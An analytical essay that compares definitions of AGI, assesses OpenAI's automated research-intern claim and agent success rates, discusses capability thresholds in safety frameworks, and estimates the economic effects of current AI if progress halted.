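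Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, makes autonomy a condition for AGI, which most of the other definitions do not. Aguirre reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and requires high autonomy, generality and intelligence together, because he thinks their combination brings the greatest power and risk. A system that only answered questions would not qualify under this definition, however good its answers were.

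### The Einstein test

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and now expects it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He considers high scores on fixed tests such as SWE-bench to be narrow optimisation, 程 (2026) reports in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. He wants evidence of originality, and has proposed training a model only on what people knew before a certain date to see whether it can work out what Einstein did next.

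People quote the test with different cutoff dates. In one version, the model's knowledge stops at 1911 and it has to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In 程's version, it stops at 1901 and the target is Einstein's papers of 1905, including special relativity. The first version gives the model much more to work from, because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and proposed that nobody in a closed room can tell gravity from acceleration, which became the central idea of general relativity.

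Nobody can give this test to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because their training data include a century of physics textbooks. Somebody would have to train a new model on old documents alone, keeping out every modern preface and footnote. Companies train leading models on far more text than exists from before 1911, so the new model might fail because it had too little training data. A pass would be extremely strong evidence of originality, but nearly everyone alive, including physicists, would fail. The test therefore makes sense for Legg's full AGI but very little sense as a minimum for human-level intelligence.

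In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who also works at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect failure. Zahavy follows Einstein's own account of discovery, in which a scientist leaps from experience to a set of axioms and then deduces their consequences. Einstein had too little data to find the axioms of general relativity by spotting a pattern, and he couldn't have deduced them because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that inventing them takes a third ability, abduction, which means coming up with a new explanation. Zahavy argues that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly do the deductions, but is "structurally incapable" of the leap.

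The proofs AI systems produced in 2026 do not refute this, because they mostly derive theorems from axioms that mathematicians already accept. VentureBeat's list of November results includes a candidate framework for combining gravity with quantum theory, which would be much closer to a leap if physicists come to accept it. But Zahavy's argument supports only the weaker conclusion that inventing a theory differs from deducing its consequences. One historical case can't settle whether a network trained to predict text could learn to do both, which has to be tested by experiment.

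### The case that AGI is already here

In February 2026 four academics at the University of California, San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. Their main argument is that people demand things of AI that they would never demand of a person. They define general intelligence as competence across many areas, with enough depth in each. By this definition, it doesn't require perfection or a humanlike mind, nor does it require mastery of every field, since a physicist who can't read music or speak Mandarin is still generally intelligent.

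Chen and colleagues then point to what the models had done. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute text chats with a person and with GPT-4.5. They picked the model as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a certain sort of character, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. Models had also solved olympiad problems, written working programs and helped with research. Chen and colleagues argue that we infer intelligence in other people from this kind of behaviour, and that we should treat machines the same way.

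One reply is that the argument works only with a lenient definition. Aguilera Briones tested a simplified version of it, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definitions. The claim held under the family based on task performance, but not under Google DeepMind's levels, the Hendrycks score or François Chollet's definition. It could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, with sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are one reader's judgement about older models. Still, the exercise shows that the argument depends mostly on the word "many".

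Chollet objects to judging intelligence by existing skill at any set of tasks, because he defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that definition, a student who solves a new kind of puzzle after seeing three examples may be more intelligent than a program that has practised on a million. In the 2025 competition for his ARC-AGI puzzles, the best entry solved 24% of a private set that people find easy. Commercial models have since done much better on those puzzles, but a higher score answers his objection only if the model needed little practice to achieve it.

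Another common objection is that AI systems lack lasting memory, and Chen and colleagues have a surprisingly good defence against it. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form new memories of facts and events, but his IQ stayed above average and nobody concluded that he had lost his general intelligence. However, he could not have learned a new office job, which would matter to an employer.

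Chen and colleagues therefore have a strong case that AGI is here, if "AGI" means what we ordinarily mean when we call a person intelligent, and the models released since February strengthen it. Their argument is about whether AI fits that concept, so estimating how many jobs AI can do or how fast the economy will grow requires separate evidence.

Applied to the best systems of late 2026, the definitions give very different verdicts.

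| Definition | Verdict | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: a transition like the industrial revolution | Not yet | Effects that may be clear only in hindsight |
| Karnofsky: the tasks of most jobs in 2016, unaided and at human cost | No | Physical work and complete projects |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone: practically irreversible change in one field | Probably yes, for mathematics | Whether the field could go back |
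| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone: the same for most of life | Arguable | How one judges potential |
| World growth of 20% to 30% a year | No | Economic statistics |
| Google DeepMind: Competent AGI | Disputed | Which tasks one includes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a score of 100% | Probably not | Lasting memory, and whether the harness counts |
| Legg: minimal AGI | Not yet, in Legg's view | Any ordinary mental task that the system fails |
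| Hassabis: the Einstein test | Untested | A model that nobody has trained |
| Chen and colleagues: broad competence, as in a person | Yes | Whether learning and memory are essential |

Anyone who wants a particular verdict can find a definition in a table like this that gives it. Aguilera Briones therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who may change it. Money can depend on the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The researchers reject profit as a measure because a narrow product like the iPhone can also earn billions.

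### OpenAI's research intern

Companies also set their own thresholds. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

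This definition specifies the kind of task and allows human help, but it doesn't state a success rate or a cost. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. That is a fair complaint about independence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

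| Tasks | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August 1 to October 18) |
| Writing code that serves models to users | – | 25% (August 1 to October 18) |

Whether these figures show that OpenAI's agents qualify as interns depends on what one expects of an intern. They qualify easily if an intern is someone who can sometimes complete a half-day task alone.

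The evidence is still good if an intern is someone who does useful work while a researcher checks in and corrects mistakes. OpenAI's September report found that humans had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents completed alone made up less than half of all successes, and the total success rate, including tasks completed with help, was above 70%. This is only a rough guide because OpenAI had changed its method by then. Its researchers do value the agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access.

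The figures don't support the idea of an intern who can be left alone with a project. An agent that completes 46% of its tasks fails at more than half of them, and somebody has to check which ones. The definition also includes tasks of a few days, but the reported rates stop at eight hours. Doubling the task length from the shorter band to the longer one lowers the success rate from 46% to 35%. If the odds of success kept falling by the same factor with every doubling, agents would complete about 17% of three-day tasks alone. That is enough to say that a system "can" do such a task, but few managers would say the same of an employee who succeeded one time in six.

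The averages also hide a large difference between kinds of work. With a 79% completion rate, a researcher might hand over the monitoring of training runs and check the alarms, but may well find it quicker to write the serving code themselves when the rate is 25%. A human intern would also be better at some tasks than others, but a comparison would require knowing how often interns complete the same requests.

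OpenAI cautioned that the rise from 23% to 46% might not be due entirely to better agents. Suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If researchers give them only coding tasks, the overall rate is 25%. If researchers later give them 39 monitoring tasks for every 61 coding tasks, the overall rate rises to 46%, even though the agents haven't improved. Something like this may have happened to a lesser degree, since OpenAI's September report found a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs. Agents have almost certainly improved as well, but the published rates don't show by how much.

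An automated *researcher* would need good research judgement. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI staff criticised the agents' research judgement and, when asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, credited them to people. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights. Anthropic measures something closer to automated research. It estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Comparing the 26% with the 46% therefore can't show which company is further ahead.

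### When a threshold is a precaution

A company's safety framework, which sets out when a model needs extra protection, also contains capability thresholds, but the burden of proof is reversed. OpenAI should have to show that a system can do a research intern's work before advertising it as one, but a company should need only the inability to rule out a danger to justify restricting a model. If it waited for proof that its model could break into a power grid, that proof might come from an actual break-in.

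Restricting a harmless model does much less harm than leaving a dangerous one unrestricted. Suppose the first mistake does 1 unit of harm and the second does 100. Restricting is then the better choice whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. A company that follows this reasoning will rightly restrict many models that turn out to be harmless.

OpenAI's framework reserves the label "critical" for the most dangerous abilities. In computer security, the 2025 version applied it to a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On August 7, 2026, according to OpenAI's September report, the company restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of "preliminary evidence" that it "may" have critical abilities of this kind. In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI allocated to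 Astra-class models in the work it analysed fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of what was freed, so the precaution reduced total computing only a little.

OpenAI reported only that Astra might have reached the critical threshold, so a headline saying that it had would have been wrong. Astra's public release in September doesn't settle the question, since a company may release a model after ruling out an ability or after adding enough safeguards to manage the risk. Leaving a model unrestricted can require a stronger claim than restricting it. If a company says that a model is below a threshold, it is claiming that the model lacks an ability, and one test with a poor prompt would be very weak evidence for that.

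## What today's systems would change if progress stopped

People who call today's AI transformative may mean that it has already changed a great deal, that it will do so as more people use it, or that better models will. We can exclude the third meaning by imagining that nobody builds a better model but people keep finding uses for the ones they have. Hardly anyone expects this, but a hospital or ministry that knows how much would still change can plan for that much without relying on a forecast of future models.

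### What exactly stops

Several things drive AI progress, and they need not all stop together.

| What stops | What could still improve |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | Training methods, and so the models themselves |
| Larger training runs | Models of the present size or smaller |
| All new models | The harnesses around today's models, their running costs and the skill of their users |
| New models and new harnesses | Running costs, users' skill and the way firms organise their work |

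If computing power stopped growing but other progress continued, models would probably keep getting better. METR estimated that AI was already helping Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as before, and that work could continue on the chips companies already own. Improvement would probably slow down, because researchers would have more ideas but would have to share the same number of chips.

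The rest of this section assumes that no new models appear but that harnesses can still improve. That leaves a lot of room for better results. In October's First Proof round, three systems that used the same model, GPT-6 Astra, solved four, seven and nine problems out of ten. Cheaper chips would also lower the cost of each solution. ProofCouncil's correct solutions cost about $210 each, and if running costs halved every two years, that would fall to about $26 after six years.

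"Today's systems" is also ambiguous, because it could include the strongest models, which are not on sale. OpenAI's October manuscripts came from a model that the company had not released, and internal Claude models produced the lattice results. If these models count, today's AI can do more mathematics than the models customers can buy. Their value for ordinary work is much harder to judge, because outsiders have seen their best proofs but not how they typically perform on routine tasks. The productivity estimates in this section describe released models, mostly from 2025, so they probably understate what the best systems of December 2026 could do.

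### Uses that nobody has built yet

*AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, argues that AGI is not near, but estimates that if companies stopped developing new models, people would need about a decade to find all the applications of the existing ones. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, has made much the same point. For an insurer's claims department to benefit from a general-purpose model, for example, somebody has to notice that it could help there, connect it to the firm's records, find out where it goes wrong and persuade the staff to use it.

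There is some evidence that people get more out of a model as they gain experience. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate in their conversations. Part of this may be selection, because people who get poor results are more likely to give up. People at 58 companies that use Claude told Anthropic in interviews that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around it, which takes far longer than buying a subscription.

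People were already making this argument around 2020 about much weaker systems. They said that if innovation in AI stopped and existing technology spread evenly, every imaginable product would contain AI, robots would do most of the labour and most people would not need to work. Critics compared this to the hype about 3D printing, which was supposed to make shops unnecessary. They also pointed out that getting a drone to avoid branches takes a series of clever ideas, so a world without innovation might not have those robots.

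The critics have mostly proved right. AI's achievements since then came largely from better models, not from wider use of the old ones. Even GPT-4, in 2023, had a 50% time horizon of only about four minutes, and the language models of 2020 were weaker still. A firm with only the 2020 models could not have handed over a day of programming, however long it spent looking for uses.

Nobody tested this, though, because better models kept arriving and firms had little reason to go on developing uses for the old ones. Whether the argument was right also depends on what counts as innovation. In the argument, transformers, the network design behind modern language models, counted as existing technology. Someone who sees training a bigger transformer as applying a known idea could therefore say that the technology of 2020 was enough. The present version of the argument has a much better starting point,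 because today's agents have finished day-long software tasks, while the 2020 version relied on robots that did not exist.

### Estimating the gain

Economists usually estimate the effect of a new technology with Hulten's theorem. For small changes, the productivity gain is roughly the share of economic output the technology affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on that share. If AI makes a tenth of all work 20% cheaper, the economy gets about 2% more from the same resources.

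Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the 2024 paper whose forecast Erdil criticised, put the affected share at 4.6% and the saving at 14.4%. Multiplying them gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, which the paper presents as an upper limit. The 14.4% comes from two experiments, on writing and customer service, which found average time savings of 40% and 14%. Their mean is 27%, which becomes a 14.4% saving in total cost because labour was a little over half of that cost. The 0.66% is the gain in output per unit of labour and capital together. Output per worker would rise by about 1% if firms also invested more in response.

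Later models have changed the share of tasks affected more than the saving per task. Acemoglu assumed that AI would be profitable for only 23% of the tasks it could help with. That figure came from a study of computer vision, in which a firm often had to pay for a system built for its own images. A language model needs much less preparation, so it is profitable for many more tasks.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, puts AI's reach in mid-2026 at 14% of all tasks, weighted by working time. But people used AI only about 10% of the times they did those tasks. Each use saved about 26% to 36% of the time (0.30 to 0.45 in natural logarithms). From these figures, we can estimate what would happen if models stayed the same and their use kept spreading.

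| Supposition | Share of work done with AI | Rise in output per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Use stays as it was in mid-2026 | 1.4% | 0.4% to 0.6% |
| People use AI every time they do the same tasks | 14% | 4% to 6.5% |
| People use AI every time, for half of all tasks | 50% | 16% to 25% |

By this measure, AI was doing less than a third as much work in 2026 as Acemoglu expected it to do within ten years. Yet if the same use became universal, the gain would be several times the gain he predicted. The 14% is also conservative, because it rests on data from late 2025, leaves out rarely used tasks and counts a task as half if AI only assists with it. The last row is close to the most optimistic ratings of what language models can speed up, and today's models may not achieve that much.

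### Why one company's estimates range from 0.6 to 5

A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 comes closest to estimating the effect of halted progress, because Anthropic assumed that models would not improve and that the whole US economy would adopt them within ten years. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task had taken with AI and how long it would have taken a professional without it. By Claude's estimates, the tasks would have averaged about 90 minutes without AI, and AI saved 80% of the time. Anthropic then weighted each task by wages and by its share of the working week, and counted tasks missing from the sample as unchanged. On these assumptions, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. That would roughly double the recent growth rate and make output per hour about 20% higher after a decade than it would otherwise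 be.

One weakness of the study is that its time estimates came from Claude, which Anthropic sells. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude's estimates correlated with the recorded times only slightly less well than the programmers' own estimates did (0.44 versus 0.50). A more serious weakness is that the study couldn't count the time people spent checking and correcting the work after the conversation ended.

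Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, revised the figure two months later.

| What the calculation assumes | Extra growth a year, in percentage points | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| As in November | 1.8 | about 20% |
| The saving on each task shrinks in line with Claude's failure rate | 1.0 to 1.2 | 10% to 13% |
| The same, and tasks that AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest | 0.6 to 0.8 | 6% to 8% |
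| As in November, but with very rare tasks included | about 5 | about 63% |

The last row, which is in a footnote, shows how fragile the method is. The new sample of a million conversations contained many more rare tasks, so Appel and colleagues had to decide how often a task must appear before it counts. Because they chose the cut-off that reproduced the original 1.8, the second study does not independently confirm the first.

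Korinek and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the index report, took their saving per task from field trials and leading firms. Their figure is about a quarter of what Claude had estimated from its conversations. A quarter of the 1.8 points is about 0.45 points a year, or a little under 5% in ten years, which is close to the 4% to 6.5% in the earlier table. For the models of late 2025, a total gain of 4% to 10% seems better supported than 20%. A gain of that size would be worth more than a trillion dollars a year in the United States, but people would compare it to the internet rather than to the industrial revolution.

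### The work that remains

Hulten's theorem works for small changes. As changes get larger, the work that AI can't do increasingly limits output. Suppose a product takes one hour of human work, and AI does a share s of that work at no cost. The rest still takes people 1 − s hours. If the people who did the automated part move to the rest, output per hour of human work rises to at most 1/(1 − s) times what it was. Automating half of the work can at most double output, and automating 90% can multiply it by at most ten.

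If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, output rises to 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times its old level. The Gradient's 2023 article *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If each takes up half of the work and writing becomes 100 times faster, output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98 times its old level. Making writing a million times faster would add almost nothing more, because people would still need buildings.

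The formula gives a generous upper limit on how much language models could raise output. According to Korinek and colleagues, management, professional, sales and office occupations employ 62.4% of American workers. If AI did all of that work at no cost, and everyone who used to do it moved into other jobs, output would rise to about 2.7 times its current level. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% extra growth a year, after which the extra growth would end. Today's systems are nowhere near doing all of this work, and even this upper limit is far below growth of 20% or 30% a year, the strictest economic test of transformative AI.

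It also assumes that an accountant can become an electrician. Until people retrain and find new jobs, output rises less and unemployment is higher. In the US data from 2010 to 2019 that Korinek and colleagues used, 19% of unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found work took a job outside those occupations.

The main objection to the formula is that the list of necessary work is not fixed. If AI lets people drop a slow step, that step no longer limits output. Email, for example, removed the need to carry most letters rather than making postmen faster. People can also switch to tasks that AI does well. Appel and colleagues found that their estimate of 1.8 points rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 if workers could substitute one task for another fairly easily. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to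 how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

History so far supports the economists on this point. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) modeled what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. In their model, 87% of the growth in productivity between 1950 and 2023 disappears. Most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks, because the tasks machines didn't do soon limited the gains from improving them at the old ones. Jones and Tonetti had to ask an AI research tool when each task was automated, a step they call "heroic", so the exact figure deserves little weight.

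If AI progress stopped, the situation would be nearly the reverse of this exercise, because the models would stay the same while people could still give them new tasks. If the historical pattern holds, the number of additional tasks today's models can take on would matter much more than how cheaply they do their current ones. For example, software accounts for about 2% of American output, so if software became free and nothing else changed, the formula gives a gain of about 2%. Any larger gain has to come from using software for work that people now do in other ways.

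Bottlenecks limit AI's harms less than its benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that if production depends on every link in a chain, somebody who breaks one link can do a lot of damage. A hacker needs only one way into a bank. Today's models find flaws in software faster than its maintainers can repair them, and this would remain true for some time even if no better model ever appeared. Productivity estimates don't include such losses.

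### How quickly use would spread

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between better AI methods, products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Methods can improve in months, but adoption is much slower, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

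Electricity also shows why owning a technology isn't enough to benefit much from it. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came some 40 years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work.

AI seems to be spreading much faster than that. According to Anthropic (2025), 40% of American employees reported using AI at work by September 2025, twice the share two years earlier, whereas electricity took more than 30 years to reach farms after reaching cities. Appel and colleagues estimate that Claude use per person could become equal across US states within two to five years, about ten times as fast as important technologies spread in the twentieth century. They base this estimate on only three months of change, and found no sign that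 poorer countries were catching up.

These figures don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because the figures measure how many people use AI, not how much of their work it changes. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to polish one letter a month is a user, but 99% of that lawyer's work may be the same as before. The estimate that people use AI on only a tenth of the occasions when it could help is a better measure of how far the technology has spread, and it is consistent with a slow transition.

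Unreliable models would slow the spread further, and their error rates would not improve if progress stopped. Appel and colleagues found that when businesses sent tasks to Claude automatically, it succeeded at about 60% of those that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded, and the models date from late 2025. But any firm with such success rates has to employ someone to find the failures. Better harnesses could help by running tests or having a second model review the work, at least for tasks where mistakes are easy to detect.

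Some obstacles have nothing to do with model quality. The Gradient essay notes that London still paid its Underground drivers nearly twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace them wholly or partly had existed for decades. It adds that housing, energy, transport and healthcare together make up more than a third of American output, and that all are heavily regulated and involve complicated physical work. AI can also make such bottlenecks worse. For example, a resident who opposes a new block of flats can now produce a polished 1,000-word objection in five minutes, and an official has to answer it.

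That essay's arguments that progress might soon stop have held up poorly. It suggested that another tenfold increase in computing power might be impractical and that good training text might run out by 2026, yet models have improved enormously since. Its arguments about housing and train drivers are more useful, because they concern what would happen if progress did stop.

A halt might speed up adoption in some places. Today, a firm may spend a year adapting its work to one model, only for the next model to make the effort pointless. A hospital has to rely on trials of software that is already several years old. If models stopped changing, the trials would stay relevant, and regulators could finish assessing a system before its maker replaced it.

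### Jobs and productivity in 2026

So far the effects on employment are small overall and seem to fall mostly on people at the start of their careers. Anthropic (2026) cites American evidence that entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI have had weaker employment growth. An update by the same researchers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

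The interviews at 58 companies fit this pattern. People there described few layoffs but less hiring, which shuts out newcomers while existing staff keep their jobs. But these companies are customers of Claude, so they are not typical firms. The gap for young workers may also have other causes. For example, software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI.

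Productivity statistics are even less informative. If today's use of AI has raised output per hour by 0.4% to 0.6% over about three years, it added at most about 0.2 percentage points a year. American productivity growth has averaged 1.8% a year since 2019 and varies by much more than that from year to year, so the effect is unlikely to be visible. A jump in total output wouldn't prove that AI was useful either, because building data centres adds to output even if the models they run are useless. Evidence from individual firms avoids some of these problems. Chen and Stratton found that firms that adopted coding agents wrote much more code but did not finish significantly more work.

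Korinek and colleagues think the labour market could be quiet either because AI's effects will remain small or because a much larger change has only just begun. Data from 2026 can't show which explanation is right. They model three scenarios, which Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* summarises for general readers. US output in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, but almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

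If progress stopped, the largest of these changes would not happen, because it depends on better models. In the scenario behind it, AI affects half of all tasks by 2030 and saves about 55% of the time on each occasion, well above what trials have found. The scenario with a 1.6% gain is the closest to a halt. The time saved per task stays at its 2026 level, while AI's reach grows from 14% to 20% of tasks and people use it on 20% of occasions instead of 10%. Unemployment rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. Some economists who reviewed the model thought this scenario understates what is already visible in the data. Others doubted whether the occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all.

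If progress stopped, the effects of today's models would also continue after 2030. If people used them on 20% of occasions in 2030 and eventually on nearly all, most of the gain and most of the disruption would come later. Finding almost no effect in 2030 would therefore not show that the final effect would be small.

### Whether science could change first

Mathematics is the field most likely to change completely with existing models, because it has few of the bottlenecks that slow the rest of the economy. Nearly all of the work is mental, and a program can check the results if someone states them correctly. A new theorem is available to everyone as soon as someone posts it, without anyone having to rebuild a factory or retrain a workforce.

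Mathematics would have changed permanently, but famous results would probably not keep arriving at the pace of 2026. Suppose an AI model attempts 4,000 problems. It has an even chance of solving each of 600 problems on every run, and no chance with the others. The first run would solve about 300, the second another 150 and the third another 75. A model that stopped improving would similarly run out of problems it could solve. After that, its output would depend on better harnesses, larger budgets for each problem and how quickly people posed new questions that it could answer.

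In laboratory sciences, the bottleneck formula applies to research itself. If a biologist spends 30% of a project's time on reading, analysing data and writing, and AI does all of that instantly, the project goes only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast, because the cells still take as long to grow. Ideas can help more if the biologist can use them to decide which experiments to skip, since a project that needs ten experiments instead of 50 also takes less time in the laboratory.

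Korinek and colleagues found that faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario, because physical tasks still limit discovery and new ideas take time to accumulate. They think this is probably a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. More than one reviewer also thought they had underestimated how much AI could accelerate technology. The 1.8 points in Anthropic's earlier estimate exclude any gains from faster science.

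AI could therefore transform science well before it transforms the economy, but mainly in fields where computers can do or check most of the work. Even there, a discovery may take a long time to affect anything outside the field. A new theorem about how fluids move doesn't by itself make an aircraft cheaper to build. Cryptography is an exception, because its theorems concern software that billions of people already use. Three days after Anthropic published its lattice results, NIST was telling organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

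Unreleased models widen this gap between science and the economy. Mathematicians can build on a theorem even if the model that proved it is never released, but an insurer can't use an unreleased model to process claims.
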